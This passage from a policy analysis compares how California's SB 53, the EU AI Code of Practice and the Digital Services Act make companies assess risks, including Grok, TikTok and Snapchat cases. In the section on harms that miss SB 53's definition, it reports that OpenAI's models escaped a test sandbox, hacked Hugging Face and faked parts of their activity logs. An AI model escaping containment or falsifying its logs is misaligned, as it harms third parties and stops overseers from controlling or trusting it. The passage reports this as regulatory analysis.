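| Discrimination, privacy, mental health | Not covered | Developer decides | Not named | Not included |

The two companies' lists differ only on manipulation, which matches the difference between the two sets of rules. Anthropic did not need to include manipulation for California, but OpenAI had to include it for the EU, whether or not it searched for unlisted risks. The open-ended duty should have had an effect in the last row, but neither company's public account contains anything there.

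This is weak evidence about what the companies do in private. California requires them to publish their frameworks, but they give the fullest account of their EU risk search to the AI Office in an unpublished Model Report. Anthropic must assess manipulation as a signatory of the Code, so its California framework cannot fully describe its work for the EU. As part of that work, it may also have considered and rejected several risks that the framework does not list. The AI Office could check by comparing each signatory's first list of possible risks with the same company's California framework.

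The two regimes also have a common origin, which could explain much of the overlap. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it said the bill would formalise practices that it and many other developers already followed. A California State Senate press release from the bill's author, Scott Wiener, likewise described it as codifying companies' voluntary commitments. The chairs of the EU Code also built on existing safety frameworks. If both sets of rules began with what companies were already assessing, similar documents are to be expected and are weak evidence of either law's effect.

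Convenience probably matters too, since a company that has to satisfy two regulators will prefer one set of categories, tests and managers. California's definition may even have narrowed OpenAI's search for risks under the Code, because the company's joint framework uses that definition's figures for severe harm.

### Certainty and enforcement

A fixed definition lets a company learn from the statute which risks it must assess, without guessing whether a regulator will later add others, such as loneliness or job losses. SB 53 adds to this certainty by barring cities and counties from making their own rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

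Businesses care about this certainty. The California Chamber of Commerce fought a 2026 bill on automated decisions about workers partly because of its "overly broad definitions or undefined standards", according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). Newsom signed the bill anyway. An open-ended duty to search for risks would draw the same complaint, with more justification, because it is meant to cover risks that nobody has defined.

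Another argument for a fixed definition is that elected legislators have a better claim than an agency or a company's safety team to decide political questions, such as whether an AI company should be held accountable for harm to elections or jobs.

The fixed definition should also make enforcement easier. California's Attorney General can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation if it fails to publish a compliant framework, breaks its own framework or misleads the public about its compliance. If the law also covered unlisted risks, the Attorney General would first have to prove that the company should have found the risk before bringing a case over it.

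SB 53 still leaves room for argument over words such as "foreseeable" and "material". It also sets no standard for the assessments, so a company can choose weak thresholds for a listed risk. The law has no systematic way to verify compliance, according to *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from the AI policy advocacy group ARI. ARI expects enforcement to depend on the press, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions.

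Two California laws enacted in September 2026 may help with verification. They set criteria for independent AI verification organisations and create a register of AI auditors by 2029 (Xinhua, *California enacts new AI auditing laws*, 2026). But they define an audit as a check of what a company needs to comply with state law, so an auditor checking compliance with SB 53 would start from that law's fixed definition of catastrophic risk.

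An early complaint shows that enforcement may depend heavily on what a company has promised. According to Fortune (2026), the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged in February 2026 that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required for models with high cyber risk. The group could make this complaint because SB 53 makes a company's commitments binding. The same rule gives companies a reason not to add unlisted risks to their frameworks, since each new promise might expose them to a penalty. A court could decide that only promises about catastrophic risk are enforceable, but a cautious lawyer would not rely on that.

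### Harms that miss the definition

A fixed threshold can exclude a serious event even when the law lists that type of event. After OpenAI's models escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, a state emergency official told legislators on 10 August 2026 that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. The law requires reports only of certain "critical safety incidents", most of which involve death, injury or catastrophic harm, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

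The official's view is open to question. Reportable incidents also include a model deceiving its developer to subvert monitoring, if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside a test "designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking, and METR's investigators found that agents had faked parts of their activity logs. Whether or not the incident was reportable, OpenAI still had to assess the risk of losing control of its models, because that is one of the three listed kinds of behaviour.

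OpenAI responded to the hack by asking California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed. According to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026), the company wanted the law to cover models still in training or evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. This would close the gap that the hack had exposed, but would not create a duty to look for other gaps.

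A fixed definition also limits what the state can learn. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes SB 53 as a response to the dilemma that acting early may entrench bad policy while waiting may leave people unprotected. The law is supposed to help by producing evidence for later rules. But the assessments that companies must publish cover only catastrophic risk as the law defines it, so they will produce a lot of evidence about biological weapons and very little about dependence or discrimination. Other states may have the same problem, since SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. New York's RAISE Act also relies on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

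The best reply is that California can pass another law when it finds another harm. It did so on 10 September 2026, when Newsom signed SB 1119, which covers minors who use companion chatbots. WilmerHale reports that operators must undergo independent child safety audits, and that a child who suffers actual harm from a violation, or the child's parent, can sue. Another law signed that day bans addictive features for users under 16 on the platforms it covers. At least for teenagers, these duties are firmer than the Code's, which still lets a developer conclude that dependence is not a systemic risk.

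SB 1119 protects only minors, however, and legislators could write it because companion chatbots were already a public concern. An open-ended duty to look for new risks is meant to apply earlier, when only the developer may have the data to notice a problem. California chose not to impose that duty, and relies on researchers, whistleblowers, journalists and users to alert the Legislature to new harms.

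## The Digital Services Act: a longer record of an open-ended list

The EU's Digital Services Act contains the kind of open-ended duty that California chose not to impose. Since 2023, the largest online platforms and search engines have had to assess "any systemic risks" of their services and publish the results. Companies have added risks to their assessments, including unhealthy relationships with chatbots. However, the clearest additions came after official guidelines, an investigation or public criticism. All of them also fall within four groups of risk that the Act names, so they didn't depend on the word "any".

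### How the duty works

The duty applies only to very large services. The Commission designated the first 19, including Facebook, TikTok and Google Search, in April 2023 (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining systemic risk*). The duty covers how a service works as a whole, including the algorithm that recommends content, whereas the EU's rules from 2000 covered only what a company did once it learned of particular illegal material.

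Under Article 34, companies must look for systemic risks that stem from the design, functioning or use of their service and its "related systems". Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, sets out the four groups that every assessment must include:

- the spread of illegal content;
- negative effects on fundamental rights, such as privacy, free expression and non-discrimination;
- negative effects on civic discourse, elections and public security;
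- negative effects relating to gender-based violence, public health and minors, and serious harm to people's physical or mental well-being.

These groups are so broad that few harms from a website or app fall outside them. Emotional dependence on a chatbot, for example, fits in the last group if the harm is serious.

Each year a company goes through roughly these steps:

1. It assesses its risks, taking account of its recommendation algorithm, content moderation, advertising and data practices, of deliberate manipulation by outsiders, and of differences between countries and languages.
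2. Under Article 35, it takes "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks it has found. It might redesign a feature, check users' ages or label AI-generated images.
3. An independent auditor checks whether it has complied.
4. It publishes the assessment, the audit and its response to the audit.

A company must also carry out a risk assessment before launching any feature likely to have a "critical impact" on the risks it has identified, and must send that assessment to the Commission. In principle this is a stronger safeguard than a yearly review, because it applies before the feature can hurt anyone. But the company makes the first judgement about which features qualify.

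The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. Regulators from the member states meet in the European Board for Digital Services, which works with the Commission to publish a yearly overview of the main risks.

### From the first reports to 2026

The public had to wait for the first assessments. In September 2024 a complainant was still trying to obtain a large social media platform's 2023 report, which the Commission had refused to release. The European Ombudsman (2026) found that the Commission's handling of the request was maladministration.

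Generative AI entered the reports gradually. Google (2024) included a heading on child safety and generative AI in its yearly assessment, and Google (2025) had one on scams and generative AI. In the 2025 round, Tech Policy Press' *Platforms Report to EU Regulators Under DSA* found surprisingly little new material on generative AI from any company except Google, even though generated images could by then pass for photographs. Companies discussed the topic mainly in connection with specific problems, such as apps that undress people in photographs and scams that use fake celebrities.

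A year later, Scott and Jahangir (2026) searched the new reports with an AI research tool for *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*. They found that most companies had treated AI as an emerging threat in 2025 but now considered generative AI when assessing many kinds of harm. The marketplace AliExpress, for example, described how AI had made fake reviews harder to detect. Some reports were not yet public, and the tool matched exact words, so it could miss companies that used different terms.

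More mentions of AI do not necessarily mean better assessment. TikTok reported that it had labelled 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in the year to March 2026, about 70% of them automatically. Scott and Jahangir point out that it is unclear whether this was all the AI-generated video on the platform. TikTok would have labelled nearly all such videos if there were 80 million, but only about a tenth if there were 750 million.

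Companies can also cut material from their reports. Digital Watch's *US platforms signal political shift in DSA risk reports* reports that LinkedIn removed references to earlier commitments on health misinformation and civic integrity, while TikTok wrote more about hate speech and elections. LinkedIn's 2025 report still included misleading health information as a risk. An open-ended duty may keep a risk on the list while the company promises less about it.

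### What Google and Snapchat added

In 2026 Google added risks involving people who use AI when they are thinking about suicide or self-harm, and users' unhealthy relationships with chatbots. The second is close to emotional dependence, for which no developer's safety framework has yet set a threshold.

On the five-step yardstick, Google has named these risks and probably screened them, because its assessments compare risks by how serious they would be without safeguards. Scott and Jahangir mention no tests or thresholds. In 2026, Google introduced related safeguards for its chatbot Gemini. Google directs users to a support hotline if a conversation suggests a possible crisis, according to KQED's *Google Updates Suicide, Self-Harm Safeguards in Gemini as AI Lawsuits Mount*, and tries to stop Gemini from simulating intimacy or acting as a companion, according to EMARKETER's *Google rolls out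 Gemini mental health features*. But the Commission has not designated Gemini's own app, so these measures are weak evidence of what the Act achieved.

Google had several other reasons to pay attention. Lawsuits alleged that its chatbot and OpenAI's led users to harm themselves. In July 2026 the campaign group Common Sense Media called the AI answers in Google Search an "unacceptable risk" to children, after more than 2,600 searches from accounts set up for 11- and 15-year-olds (Axios' *Google's AI search fails child-safety tests* (2026)). The Board also raised concerns that month about chatbots and children's mental well-being. The Act required Google to consider mental well-being every year, so its report was an obvious place to address these concerns, but there is no evidence that Google took them up because of the Act.

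The cause is clearer for Snapchat, which added two risks in 2026, children under 13 getting onto the platform and criminals recruiting children. Scott and Jahangir connect both with the Commission's July 2025 guidelines on protecting minors. The Commission wrote those guidelines under Article 28, which imposes a separate duty on all online platforms accessible to minors, so they did not come from the open-ended risk assessment.

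A European Commission investigation explains Snapchat's two additions at least as well, because they match the Commission's suspicions almost exactly. The Commission's *Commission investigates Snapchat's compliance with child protection rules* (2026) announced formal proceedings on 26 March, partly over the recruitment of minors for criminal purposes. The Commission also suspected that Snapchat was failing to keep out children under 13, according to EU Reporter's *Digital Services Act*.

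Dataconomy reports that the Commission had based its case partly on three years of Snapchat's own risk assessments. So even if the yearly duty did not lead Snapchat to find these risks itself, it gave officials documents they could check for gaps. Snapchat said it continuously reviews and strengthens its safeguards as risks change. The Commission is still investigating whether those safeguards work.

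### Why X's reports missed Grok

X's reports are the clearest failure, because the risk was already known and on the list. The Act's preamble gives child sexual abuse material as an example of illegal content. Other companies had noticed that AI was making the problem worse. Instagram's 2025 report included "nudification tools" among emerging trends, and TikTok's covered AI-generated sexual images made without consent.

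Yet X had produced three annual reports without assessing its chatbot Grok as a possible risk, according to the legal scholar Vergnolle (2026) in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*. In one report, X called child abuse material a "highly adversarial area" but rated its spread as a "low risk item". Vergnolle cites a count by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, that at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse spread on X during the scandal over Grok's picture editor.

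X might have left Grok out because it regarded the chatbot as a separate product. Vergnolle examined the legal and technical links between the two and concluded that X should have assessed Grok, because it is either part of X's service or a "related system". A company can overlook even a risk the law names if it doesn't assess the product that creates the risk.

The duty to assess major features before launch should have dealt with this. The Commission opened an investigation on 26 January 2026, partly to determine whether X had carried out such an assessment before adding Grok's features, according to Advanced Television's *EC probes Grok, X*. The investigation was still open in early December.

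X's 2026 report acknowledged that AI features can make "synthetic intimate imagery" cheaper to produce. The scandal and the investigation probably prompted X to name this risk. But Scott and Jahangir found that X treated it mostly as a problem with images made elsewhere and then posted on X, which played down the role of X's own chatbot. Vergnolle doubts that the EU's new ban on sexual deepfakes is a better answer than firmly enforcing its existing rules.

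| Risk added or discussed | Group named in the Act | How far it got | Most likely trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google: suicide, self-harm and unhealthy relationships with chatbots | Mental well-being | Named and probably screened; safeguards in a separate app | Lawsuits and public criticism |
| Snapchat: users under 13; criminal recruitment of children | Protection of minors | Named; Commission investigating the safeguards | Guidelines and the investigation |
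| X: sexual images made with AI | Illegal content; gender-based violence | Named in 2026, mostly as images made elsewhere | Scandal and the investigation |

### Thin assessments and what outsiders can do about them

Critics often complain that companies blame risks on bad users and say less about their own design. Liberties and EPD's *From First to Second Iteration* (2026), a civil society review of how platforms assessed risks to elections and public debate, discusses this distinction. In passages that the European Board for Digital Services (2026) quotes in its second report, Booking.com wrote of "ill-intended users", and Temu of traders outside the EU who don't know EU law. A company that sees a risk this way will tend to respond by removing content and banning accounts, not by changing its algorithm.

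Some companies are more specific. Shein acknowledged that unlimited scrolling could encourage people to shop compulsively, and the pornography site XNXX wrote that algorithms built to maximise engagement may favour illegal or harmful material. These admissions are more useful than a general warning about criminals because an auditor or regulator can ask what the company did about the risks it named.

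*Measuring Risk II* (2026), by KGI, a research institute at Georgetown University, compared what Snap and YouTube told the EU in 2025 with internal documents that came out in American lawsuits. It found a wide gap between the two. The documents showed that the companies could measure risks to minors in far more detail than they published, and KGI wants them to publish such measurements instead of describing their safeguards. Lawyers choose court exhibits to win cases, so the documents may not be representative, but they undercut any claim that these risks are too hard to measure.

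The Commission has made similar criticisms. Sarah K (2026), in *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement*, an article for the Center for Countering Digital Hate, reports that the Commission called Meta's assessment of risks to children under 13 "incomplete and arbitrary" in a preliminary finding, because Meta had not properly considered outside evidence. The Commission also fined Temu €200 million after finding that the company had relied on general information about online shopping instead of examining its own service. Temu had identified the right risk, illegal products, but had done too little to find out how its own recommendations might spread them.

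Auditors can expose a weak assessment but can't make a company change it. In 2026, Pornhub again refused to check the age of every visitor, arguing that this would push people to less safe sites and threaten adults' privacy. Its auditor, FTI Consulting, rejected the argument and rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row. Auditors have also commented on how companies look for risks. In its *DSA Audit Implementation Report* (2025), Google responds to recommendations on both main paragraphs of Article 34.

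### What the Board's reports add

The Board's second report, from 1 July 2026, draws on the risk assessments of 25 services as well as audits, research and submissions from civil society. It includes risks that the companies did not identify if several independent experts support them. This is a useful check on what companies leave out, and the Model Reports that developers send to the AI Office have no similar check.

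Save the Children Denmark, for example, warned that companies now build AI tools into children's apps by default, so children may come across image manipulation tools without looking for them. The charity said this risk "may currently be overlooked". A German association of women's counselling centres complained that companies often assess abuse only within their own platform, even though violent partners use technology to extend abuse that began elsewhere.

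The Board mostly treats AI as a factor that makes other risks worse, and its chapter on risks follows the order of the four groups in Article 34. This makes it easy to see how AI affects elections or hate speech, but a harm outside those groups would have no obvious place in the report.

The report has less influence than it could have. The Act requires the Board to identify best practices for reducing risks, but the Board has declined to do so in both editions because the rules are still new. The Board also states that nothing in the report is guidance on compliance or a judgement of any company. *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (2026), an academic critique of the first edition, argues that the Board needs to examine companies' assessments critically and draw more on outside research. The second edition uses a lot of outside material, but a company that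 disagrees with the report's account of the risks can ignore it.

A report on 1 July is well timed, however. Google's assessments for 2024 and 2025 are both dated 28 August, so a company like Google has about eight weeks to consider new suggestions.

### Enforcement over addictive design

The Act's preamble refers to interfaces that may encourage behavioural addiction, but the list in Article 34 doesn't mention addictive design. On 6 February 2026 the Commission nevertheless reached a preliminary finding that TikTok's design broke the Act, partly because endless scrolling could put users into "autopilot mode". TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*).

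In November, the Commission made a new preliminary finding about "rabbit holes", in which TikTok's "For You" feed shows a user more and more videos about, for example, sadness or body image. According to the Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, the finding covers both how TikTok assessed the risk and what it did about it.

TikTok's 2025 assessment discussed this risk in terms of "Concentrated Content", meaning videos that are harmless now and then but may cause problems if watched repeatedly. Officials accepted that TikTok had identified some of the issues, but said it had not analysed them properly or put suitable safeguards in place (Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*). For instance, the Commission considers TikTok's "not interested" button ineffective. *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok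 violate its digital rules* (Chan, 2026) reports that the Commission wants TikTok to stop using viewing time to choose videos and instead give more weight to what users say they want. TikTok called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate" and can respond before the Commission decides.

If the finding stands, a company will have broken the law by superficially assessing a risk that it identified itself and that the law's list does not name. That would be a valuable precedent for open-ended duties, because companies could not meet them with a brief assessment and a minor product change. The precedent would be limited, however, because the Commission can rely on the Act's express reference to mental well-being and does not have to show that "any systemic risks" extends beyond the four groups. The case has also taken more than two years so far.

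### How far the comparison with the AI Code goes

| | Digital Services Act | AI Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Binding on every designated service | Voluntary, though the AI Act's duties bind developers anyway |
| Named risks | Four very broad groups | Four specified risks, plus examples |
| Test for an unlisted risk | Stems from the service's design, functioning or use | Must be specific to high-impact capabilities, among other conditions |
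| Publication | Assessments and audits | Summaries, where necessary |
| Outside checks | Yearly audit of compliance | Independent evaluators for identified risks, with exceptions |

Most of these differences should make the Digital Services Act better than the Code at bringing in new risks. A platform can't avoid the duty by declining to sign, and it can't exclude a harm on the grounds that weaker technology also causes it. Researchers can read the platform's report and point out what is missing.

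Platform harms are also easier to observe than the risks of an unreleased model. Outsiders could count Grok's images and run thousands of searches on Google because the services were already in use. A developer assessing an unreleased model has no users to study, and some of the worst risks, such as a model escaping control, should be identified before they cause any harm. A poor record on platforms would therefore be a bad sign for the Code, but a good record might not carry over.

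Comparing the DSA with the Code is complicated, though, because the DSA's listed groups of risks are so broad that platforms rarely need its open-ended clause. The Code's four specified risks leave out far more, so its open-ended clause could make a bigger difference if the AI Office enforced it.

A more direct comparison will soon be possible. In August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, which brings it under Articles 34 and 35. The duties start four months after a company receives notice of its designation, so OpenAI's first assessment is due in December. OpenAI will have to consider serious harm to users' mental well-being, whether or not the harm is specific to advanced models. But OpenAI could argue that long personal conversations fall outside the service it has to assess, because the Commission designated ChatGPT as a search engine. The Commission's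 decision on Grok may show how much of a chatbot a company can leave out of its assessment.
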